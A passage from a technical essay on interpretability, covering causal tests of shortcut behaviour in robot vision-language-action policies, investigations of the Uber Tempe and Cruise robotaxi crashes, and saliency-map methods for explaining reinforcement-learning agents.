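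*Attention masking* stops one group of tokens from attending to another, for example the action tokens from attending to the instruction, without changing the inputs. If behaviour changes, the network needed that connection, but if it doesn't, the information may still have arrived by another route.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split the activations into parts that people can name. It is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds h from it:

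- z = top k of W(h − b)
- rebuilt h = Wᵀz + b

W and b are learned numbers, and "top k" keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Grant and colleagues kept 64 entries and made z four or eight times as long as h. Because so few entries are active at once, each tends to specialise, and an analyst can look for one that is active mainly when the task involves a bowl. Labelling that entry "bowl" is a guess until someone switches it off and checks whether the robot behaves differently. Grant and colleagues trained over 520 of these autoencoders and matched entries to 79 concepts. Switching off a single entry made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, depending on the model, perhaps because each concept is spread over several entries.

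They also tested a kind of autoencoder that averaged over the 50 movement slots π0.5 fills at once. It reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the rebuilt activations. The missing variation distinguished approaching an object from gripping it.

Sparse autoencoders need a lot of varied data, which robotics lacks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) therefore worked with single units whose output weights pointed towards words such as "fast" and "slow", and forced those units on. In simulation, forcing on the "fast" units made an arm controlled by a model called OpenVLA move 27.73% further on average than forcing on the "slow" ones, even though nobody had trained the model on what its movements mean in words.

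### Replaying coordinates

Grant and colleagues used patching to test whether a policy like the one that dropped the can of soup follows its instruction or replays a movement. They recorded the policy's activations while it did task A in scene A. Then they ran it in scene B with an instruction for task B, and at every time step they replaced activations in its action expert with the recorded ones. If the copied activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should move toward the cup in scene B. If they represented places, the arm should repeat its path from scene A, even if something was in the way.

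They tested this on five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, and on a small policy without language as a control, running more than 420,000 episodes across all their experiments. Much of the work used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. With π0.5, the arm followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%.

The rate depends on how one scores a movement that resembles both tasks. Grant and colleagues compare directions with the cosine, which is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

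Δ = cos(movement, task A's movement) − cos(movement, task B's movement)

A movement counts for A if Δ is above 0.05 and for B if it is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie, which the headline rate excludes. If both tasks begin by lowering the arm, many steps will be ties. Ties made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 and 60.0% for X-VLA, a model with about a billion parameters. The alternative is to count every step and measure how often Δ is above zero.

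| Model | Ties left out | All steps counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

In the last column, the figures for X-VLA and GR00T also use a different measure, the direction the gripper travels. Only 5.6% of GR00T's steps were ties on that measure, so ties can't explain its fall from 57.0% to 6.7%. The change of measure probably does. SmolVLA's two figures agree because its scoring has no ties. Its rate is an average of 78.6% when the copied activations went into the action expert and 25.6% when they went into the vision-language part, where the arm tended to stall. Even for π0.5, comparing whole paths instead of single steps lowers the rate to 87.0% over 338 episodes, and to 45.8% in the 24 episodes with long tasks.

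The effect also appeared on a real arm running π0.5. When the researchers copied in activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although it was instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they copied activations from the toy task into the stacking task, it switched tasks in 18 of 26 trials. It never switched without copying, and random changes of the same size caused one switch in 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or the wrong block.

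If the soup policy works this way, the can would have landed in the same spot wherever the basket stood, so the robot did not misjudge the basket's position.

The copying experiments support this less directly than a reader might conclude from their numbers. The copied activations went into layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, the last two of its 18 layers (numbered from 0). A robot that receives another run's final activations at every step can be expected to roughly repeat that run's movements. So the experiments show that the activations specify a path by this stage and that the remaining computation does not correct it against the scene, but they don't show that the network computed the path without using information about the scene. On the real arm, the policy went to the object's new position when no activations were copied. Grant and colleagues add that the path might be defined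 relative to the scene instead of by fixed points in the workspace, but they did not test this.

### Used and overridden

Unaltered policies are better evidence about the soup can. Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs by switching the positions of the requested object and another object, without changing the instruction, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, it closed almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

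They then measured attention from the words that name the object to patches of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In the older models π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not shift with the bottle. So π0.5 seems to have kept its visual grounding, the ability to find a named object in an image, although its arm mostly goes elsewhere. The model might encode the bottle's location without using it, or it might use the location but be influenced more strongly by something else.

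Masking can distinguish these because the instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. Action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or to image tokens that have attended to it. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. For this test, they did not count a grasp if the moved object was where another task's object had been in training, which lowers the baseline from 42 to 29.

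| Route blocked | Moved object reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

Blocking the instruction's route through the image reduced the number of reaches to zero, so the policy did use its grounding, and its few successes depended on it. Blocking the instruction's direct route more than doubled the number of reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm away from the object, mostly towards where the object used to be.

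In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. In these scenes, finding the object and recalling its usual place lead to the same spot, so neither training nor an ordinary test shows that the two compete.

Zhang and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a correction that needs no retraining. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and adding a series of small steps, each in a direction v that the network predicts. At every step they also compute v with each route blocked (for the image route, only the main camera and the words that name objects):

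- g = v − v with the image route blocked
- d = v − v with the direct route blocked
- corrected direction = v + 5g − d

This amplifies the image route's contribution and removes the direct route's. On tasks with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. When the object was milk, π0.5 reached it in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0.

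A cruder correction strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. This reduced successful reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the failed grasps landed on the butter, which was in the soup's old place, because the correction had amplified the shortcut of reaching for that place along with the grounding.

The separated correction did not help with barbecue sauce. Attention from its name was little stronger on the right bottle than elsewhere, so there was no grounding to amplify. Someone watching only the arm could not tell this failure from one in which π0.5 had located the object but the direct route determined the action.

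### Scene or instruction

The studies all found that these policies fall back on familiar behaviour, but they reached different conclusions about what selects it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction, always to something visible and within reach. In simulation, four models chose the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 chose the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Linear probes nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly.

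The probes read the token positions that hold the instruction, which is where the object's name went in, so they show that the network had not erased the name. They provide little evidence about whether the name reached the action expert in a usable form, so this may not be a clear case of information that is encoded and not used. Language also had some influence. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share one scene. Jiang and colleagues say that they have not established a causal mechanism.

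Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of change and got a different result for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA returned to the location of the scene's usual task, which is a scene shortcut. But π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the *newly requested* object had stood in training. This is an instruction shortcut, because the words changed the arm's destination. Jiang and colleagues, also using LIBERO's object tasks, found that π0.5's destination depended on the scene instead, and the reason for the difference is unclear. They counted committed approaches to an object, while Zhang and colleagues counted where the gripper first closed and used only five pairs of scene and request. The two teams may also have used differently fine-tuned versions of the model.

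Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closer to Zhang's position in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They labelled 381 runs in which they had altered the scene or the instruction for π0.5. In 69%, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, which was the original task's, another trained task's or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any coherent path in 4%. The arm followed the target when they shifted it by ten centimetres, but often went to the usual slot when they swapped two objects. In nine runs they did both, and each time the arm tracked the wrong object, which now stood near the usual slot, to its shifted position. Chen and colleagues conclude that this is "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback".

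That conflicts with a literal reading of the replay account, as does a further test in which Zhang and colleagues moved objects and left their old places empty. The unmodified π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved 20 to 30, and 24% of those moved further. A policy that can do this should cope with a five-centimetre shift, at least in the object it has to grasp. A shift in the basket that receives the object may be harder to handle, and other policies are worse at tracking. π0.5 most likely selects a familiar movement and uses vision to adjust it near the end. Pure replay may still be the right explanation for the policy that dropped the soup.

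Masking experiments complicate the claim that vision dominates. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked routes in π0.5 and OpenVLA. These are some of the success rates for π0.5:

| Route blocked | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| Action tokens reading the instruction | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Action tokens reading the image | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Exchange between image and instruction | 11.5% | 71.5% |

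π0.5 needs its instruction, although the second row might suggest that it hardly does. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the policy cannot tell from the scene alone which one to do. The last row shows that the instruction affects its actions through the image tokens. In contrast, OpenVLA's success fell to zero on every set of tasks when the action tokens could not read the text.

Wulff and Cangelosi also found effects of language inside the network. Empty instructions and reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", strongly affected both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, while names of objects that were not in the scene had only a weak effect. Their test compares predicted movements with the original demonstration, so it shows that words influence the movement but not whether the model interprets them correctly.

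Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement, because instructions matter most when a scene allows several tasks. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal tasks but only from 91.0% to 31.6% on the Object tasks, where each scene normally goes with one task. OpenVLA-OFT still had a 96.0% success rate on the Object tasks with no instruction.

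Grant and colleagues also showed that π0.5 uses the goal in such scenes. When they replaced the instruction with filler words, the model completed the chosen Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one fixed pattern, computed from runs with the real instruction, to the activations at an early layer raised this to 113, while a random pattern of the same size gave 6. The pattern is added near the start of the vision-language part, so the rest of the network still has to turn it into a movement. This makes the result stronger evidence that the model uses the goal than copying in activations just before the output.

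### States the network never enters

Each of these interventions can put a network into a state that does not arise in normal operation, where its behavior may reveal little about how it usually works. Grant and colleagues found that, at layer 16, their copied activations were an average distance of 46.9 from the normal range, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations, and only 0.4% fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary ones. Random changes of the same size were at least as unusual, but they made the arm follow task A no more often than chance. This shows that not every large disturbance has the same effect, but the network with copied activations was still in an abnormal state.

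Chen and colleagues found that replacing the internal state that π0.5's action expert reads could direct the arm towards a different object without producing a working policy. When they used the state from a different task, π0.5 ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the control runs. But it never completed that task, and it stopped completing its original one.

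The same doubt applies to masking, since the fall from 29 reaches to zero could mean that the mask simply broke π0.5. This is unlikely, because when Shi and colleagues blocked a similar exchange between image and instruction, π0.5 could still move and grasp, and it succeeded in 71.5% of the familiar Object tasks. Damage is an even less likely explanation for the rise from 29 to 64, because it seldom makes a robot better at finding things. Shi and colleagues caution that masking shows what a network needs under one particular intervention, and that the failures it causes need not resemble natural ones.

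### Narrow demonstrations

A different worry is that the benchmark produces the shortcuts. LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, and most of its scenes go with a single task. Chen and colleagues express this with conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the task T remains once a cue is known:

H(T | instruction) ≈ 0 and, outside the Goal tasks, H(T | scene) ≈ 0

Either cue is enough to identify the task. If the demonstrations for each task also follow nearly the same path, a policy that looks up a path by its instruction fits the data as well as one that locates the object. The imitation objective doesn't favour the policy that locates the object, just as the driving recordings didn't favour the pedestrian over the brake light as a cue.

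More data of the same kind does not help much. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original demonstrations from 25% to 100%, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar versions. Grant and colleagues likewise found no change in their copying results when they cut the training data to a tenth.

To make the shortcut fail, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene was different, and trained on the matching pairs together. With swapped objects, the average success of π0.5 rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations in each condition, success at positions absent from the training data rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In their first attempt on the Object tasks, they had mirrored each scene front to back, which changed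 the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the instruction no longer determined the movement and the image gave the policy too little information to choose the right one.

The worry is justified to the extent that the shortcuts come from the structure of the demonstrations. But they also appear on real robots after narrow training, so they are not an artefact of simulation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on the same LIBERO demonstrations, and only π0.5's attention still followed an object that had been moved. The base models already differed in this way before fine-tuning, so the final round of training does not explain everything. Policies with broader training may rely less on familiar places, but these experiments did not test the newest ones. Grant and colleagues call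 it an unexplored question whether the new abilities of π0.7 come from recombining skills or from a larger stock of memorised movements.

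## How crash investigators trace a failure across subsystems

Crash investigators have a single event and whatever the vehicle recorded, whereas researchers who study robot arms can run the same scene hundreds of times. Investigators of two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, still produced detailed causal explanations by following recorded values from one module of the car to the next.

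### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes and does not assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

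The driving system was a chain of modules. Perception combined cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction forecast where each object would go, and planning chose the car's own path. An Uber engineer, Matt Ranney, in the talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, described perception as mostly learned, prediction as a mixture of learned models and hand-coded algorithms, and planning as the place where the software enforced traffic laws. That was a general description, not one of the exact version in the crash. The rules that mattered most in Tempe were design choices by Uber's engineers:

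- An object's label determined its assumed goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally travel along that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and counted as stationary.
- The object's earlier positions also shaped the forecast, but whenever its label changed, the software stopped using them.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assumed goal. The system could still forecast a crossing from her movement, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

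It never did so. The system recorded these labels and forecasts:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
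| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the system relabeled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When it kept a label long enough to collect a few new positions, it combined them with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. The planner could still steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it could not.

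The car slowed from 44.7 mph to 40.5 mph during this time because the planner had decided, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn on its route at the next intersection. Someone watching a video might have taken this for a reaction to the pedestrian.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when this second began. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, and it began to do this 0.2 seconds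 before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Because these rules are explicit, one can estimate what each contributed. Removing only the one-second delay would have started the alert and the gradual slowing a second earlier, because the collision was already unavoidable within the limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had also been free to brake just to reduce the force of a crash, with braking that built up at no more than 5 m/s³, it would still have been travelling at over 30 mph when it reached her. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been around 22 mph. These rough figures ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that the delay made little difference to the car's own braking unless the other rules changed too,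 although an earlier alert might have helped the operator.

The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the driving system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

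Uber had also removed some of the protection against such a lapse. Its self-driving system switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work.

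The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It did not include the system's wrong labels and forecasts in the probable cause. The NTSB expected a system under development to make such errors and held that Uber should have planned for them.

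The explanation is weakest for the learned perception system. According to the NTSB, the system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalkers. That explains why the system did not predict that she would cross, but not why it labelled her wrongly, since the NTSB also states that it could identify pedestrians. The records show when the label switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but not what in the sensor data caused the switches.

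### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about six metres with her trapped underneath. The report released by Cruise (2024), which it had commissioned from a law firm, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent traced the second movement through these steps:

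1. The car detected a collision. To work out where on the car it had occurred, the collision system looked up the positions of tracked objects just before impact.
2. The lidars used for this tracking could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front.
3. The system concluded that this was a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane.
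4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the system did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
5. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car reached 7.7 mph. The trapped pedestrian caused a mismatch in the wheels' rotation, which put the car into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after impact and brought it to a stop three seconds later.

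Exponent called the mistaken detection of a side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car where it was, much like the two corrections in the earlier braking example, so the sequence of events alone does not justify ranking one error above the other.

Cruise's labels were also unstable. Unlike Uber's system, Cruise's labelled the pedestrian correctly at first, but it did so only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement because, after a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, including objects it could not identify, so a correct label would have led to the same response. Investigators had to know what the next module did with the labels to tell that unstable labels helped cause the Uber crash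 but made no difference to the dragging in the Cruise crash.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian. Cruise used a deep learning model to forecast the movements of other road users. Shortly before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the forecasts for the two were consistent with a collision. The system compared each forecast with the robotaxi's own planned path but did not consider whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that this shows the need to consider "functional insufficiencies", where the design is inadequate even though its parts do what their designers intended.

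Exponent and Koopman also draw different conclusions about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that, to do so, it would have had to command braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent emphasises that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, and that this car had enough time to stop. They agree on the timings, but Exponent compares the car with a human driver, while Koopman compares it with what the car could have done.

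### Records and replays

Both investigations depended on intermediate outputs with agreed meanings. In Tempe, "bicycle, stationary" meant the same to the NTSB as to the engineers who wrote the rules for the next module, so investigators could follow an error from perception to prediction and then to braking. They needed the rules as well as the records. If they hadn't known the rule about discarding earlier positions, they might have seen the sequence of labels as only a recognition problem and concluded that a better classifier was the only remedy.

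Investigators also have to trust the company that holds the data. The NTSB compared the speeds in Uber's records with those from Volvo's separate recorders, and they agreed. But Volvo's recorders did not store the output of Uber's perception module, so they could not confirm the labels. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. The public version of its analysis has most of the planning details blacked out, so readers cannot check the rules.

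Investigators can test an explanation by changing part of the system and replaying the recorded data. Ranney describes how Uber fed recorded sensor data through its full software, with a simulated vehicle in place of the real one. The other road users could only repeat what they did originally, so when a new version of the software stopped where the old one had kept going, recorded cars drove through the simulated one. This limitation matters less for finding when the new software would first have braked, because until then the simulated car can follow the original path.

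Uber replayed the Tempe data with its software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version kept objects' earlier positions when their labels changed, and it also had new emergency braking rules and other changes. The replay is therefore good evidence that better software would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which change would have been enough. Keeping earlier positions would not correct the labels, so perception had probably changed too. A more precise test would keep the original labels, errors included, and change only the rule about earlier positions. If the system then forecast that she would cross, investigators could attribute the failed forecast to the original rule, despite the errors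 in perception.

### When one network maps cameras to steering

If a single network that mapped camera images directly to steering and braking had been driving in Tempe, much of the NTSB's explanation would still apply, including the operator's phone use, the disabled Volvo system and Uber's decision to use one operator. Investigators could also replay the drive with altered images, for example by removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk, to see whether the network braked. This could establish which features of the scene led to the failure.

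Investigators would lose the table of labels and forecasts. The network might have failed to detect the woman, expected her to stay in the next lane, or detected the danger but not braked. These failures would look the same from outside but need different repairs. Even the car's gradual slowing would be hard to interpret, because no separate plan would show that it was slowing for the turn.

A common reply is that such a network can also output detections and forecasts. If h is the network's internal representation, it can have two branches:

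- action = d(h)
- detections = g(h)

Developers can train the second branch, g, on labelled scenes and have the car record its outputs, as a modular car does. If g had reported a pedestrian five seconds before impact, investigators could rule out a sensor that failed to detect her, because the information must have reached h. But d does not take g's detections as input. It may rely on other information in h, so the car could fail to brake for a pedestrian whom g had located correctly, or brake properly for one whom g had missed. Like the linear probes used on robot policies, g shows what information the network encodes, but not whether the network uses that information to drive. A similar question applies to text that a driving model writes alongside its actions.

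In a modular car, investigators could change the label that perception passes on from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" and rerun the later modules. In the branched network, changing the detections would have no effect, because no other part of the network uses them. Investigators would have to change h until the output of g changed, then check whether the action changed too. The result would be harder to interpret, since changing h might also alter other information that d uses, or put the network into a state that never occurs on the road. Comparing the branches over thousands of recorded drives would avoid these problems but be less conclusive, since fog, for instance, could make both the detections and the braking worse even if neither depended on the other.

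A network can be designed so that its readable outputs affect the car's actions. If the planner receives only the detections, so that action = d(g(h)), a wrong detection can directly explain a wrong action, but the planner loses any information the detections leave out. Training also has to keep the outputs' meanings fixed, or the planner may learn to compensate for a constant error, as in the braking example. Alternatively, a separate safety check can use the detections to override the planner, similar to the checks Waymo runs on its readable outputs. Investigators could then use the records to explain why the check stopped the car, but if it did not step in, they could not use them to explain why the network chose that path.

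## Explaining a single decision

In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework*, Huber (2024) recalls a ride in a family car that recognised traffic signs and adjusted its speed to them. Once, it slowed far more than seemed necessary. Unlike the investigators in Tempe, the people on board had no table of labels and forecasts to consult, and they could not tell whether the car had misread a sign, the cruise control had malfunctioned, or the car had correctly read a sign they had overlooked.

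A local explanation of this decision would identify what made the car slow down at that moment instead of keeping its speed. If the car were a classifier, the explanation could stop at the camera image. An agent's choice also depends on what it expects to follow. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate this with a number called the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected return (with later rewards discounted by γ) if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy

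V(s) is the same estimate for the state as a whole, where the policy also picks the first action. Some agents take the action with the highest Q-value. Actor-critic agents instead have two outputs, one that scores the actions and one that estimates V.

Because Q counts later rewards, the reason for an action may be something the agent has yet to do, as when the Uber car slowed for a turn further along its route. The reason may also lie in the past, since an agent with memory can respond to things no longer in view. There is often no correct answer to compare the action with. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that a reward function specifies an agent's goals only indirectly, so even an optimal strategy may not be what people expect.

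### Saliency maps

A saliency map can cover the whole agent as well as its perception component, by scoring how strongly the agent's output responds to changes in each part of the image. The quickest way to compute one uses gradients, which measure the response to very small changes:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Here f is the output and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. One backward calculation gives a value for every pixel in the image. But *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) reports that such maps are hard to read, and argues that the tiny changes in brightness they are based on need not resemble anything that happens in the game.

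Their alternative is to blur one small region at a time and see how much the output changes. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance, the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen. Greydanus and colleagues then compute two scores for each region:

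- policy saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²
- value saliency = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

π is the list of action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The two maps can differ, because something may affect how well the game is going without affecting what to do next. In Space Invaders, the policy map marked an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the value map marked it once the agent had fired and a reward was close.

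To check the saliency method, the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert and added "hint pixels" to the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control agents got random hints. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps distinguished them by showing that the agents with informative hints depended heavily on those pixels. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue in a known place.

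Greydanus and colleagues' results for Pong are harder to interpret. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While it prepared this shot, the saliency map marked the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to that opponent. However, they made the map by blurring parts of only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier frames. It could have remembered the ball's position, in which case blurring the ball would have made little difference.

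They also tried to measure the importance of memory by shrinking the stored values by 1%. In both Pong and Breakout, the action scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. But they acknowledge that the policy might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### The chosen action and the others

The policy score combines changes to all the actions, including those the agent did not choose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show why this is a problem. In the position, the program Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop. White's queen has no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it changes the value of every move.

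Their method, SARFA, looks for changes that specifically affect the chosen action. It converts the Q-values to relative preferences with the softmax function, which makes them positive and gives them a sum of 1, and then computes:

- Δp = the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature changes
- K = 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the preferences among the *other* actions shift
- saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

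Suppose an agent scores "left" at 5 and both "right" and "fire" at 1, so it goes left. Blurring one patch raises "fire" to 3, and blurring another lowers "left" to 3. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives both patches a score of 2. SARFA gives the first patch 0.17 and the second 0.30, because blurring the second directly weakened the preference for going left. SARFA is not always reliable, though. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that near the end of Pac-Man games, when little food remained, SARFA began to associate nearby features with directions the agent did not take, possibly because K dominated the score.

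*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering the input. One test replaced the learned weights in the network's last layer with random numbers. This layer produces the action scores, so a faithful map should change considerably. Maps made with the original blurring method changed little, but they changed much more when the researchers measured only the effect of blurring on the chosen action.

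Another test starts with the whole image hidden and uncovers the most salient pixels first. If the saliency map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. For state values in Pac-Man, maps made by covering regions with black squares scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, while random maps scored 0.53. When the pixels were hidden with random noise instead, the same maps scored only 0.54, while random maps scored 0.85. A map therefore measures the agent's sensitivity to one way of removing information and may poorly predict its sensitivity to another.

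No method did well at everything. SARFA was best at explaining the choice of action, while covering regions was best at explaining state value. Someone who wants to know why the car slowed would need a map that explains the choice of action, because a map that explains state value might mark things that made the situation worse whatever the car did.

### Testing the stories people tell about maps

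People usually want more from a map than a list of sensitive pixels. They infer what the agent has learned and what it is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers had justified such inferences. From a pool of 90 papers they extracted 46 claims, which came from 11 of the papers:

| What researchers did with the map | Claims |
|---|---|
| Treated salient areas as the agent's focus | 46 |
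| Proposed an explanation of its behaviour | 40 |
| Added further experimental evidence | 3 |

Some of the claims would be hard to test at all, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Eight of the listed claims, including the Pong explanation, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of the eight had a follow-up experiment. One of the few tested claims was that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. The researchers who proposed it placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it.

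Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form:

*concept X* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *representation R*, resulting in *behaviour B*

The next step is to change X in a way that should not matter if the claim is true. The researchers did this in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose internal state can be edited. If they move an enemy, the game draws a normal screen with the enemy in its new place, whereas blurring pixels can produce images that the game would never draw. They used gradient maps, blurring maps and maps made by masking whole objects to test three claims about agents trained with a single algorithm.

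In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. Saliency at the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The high saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position.

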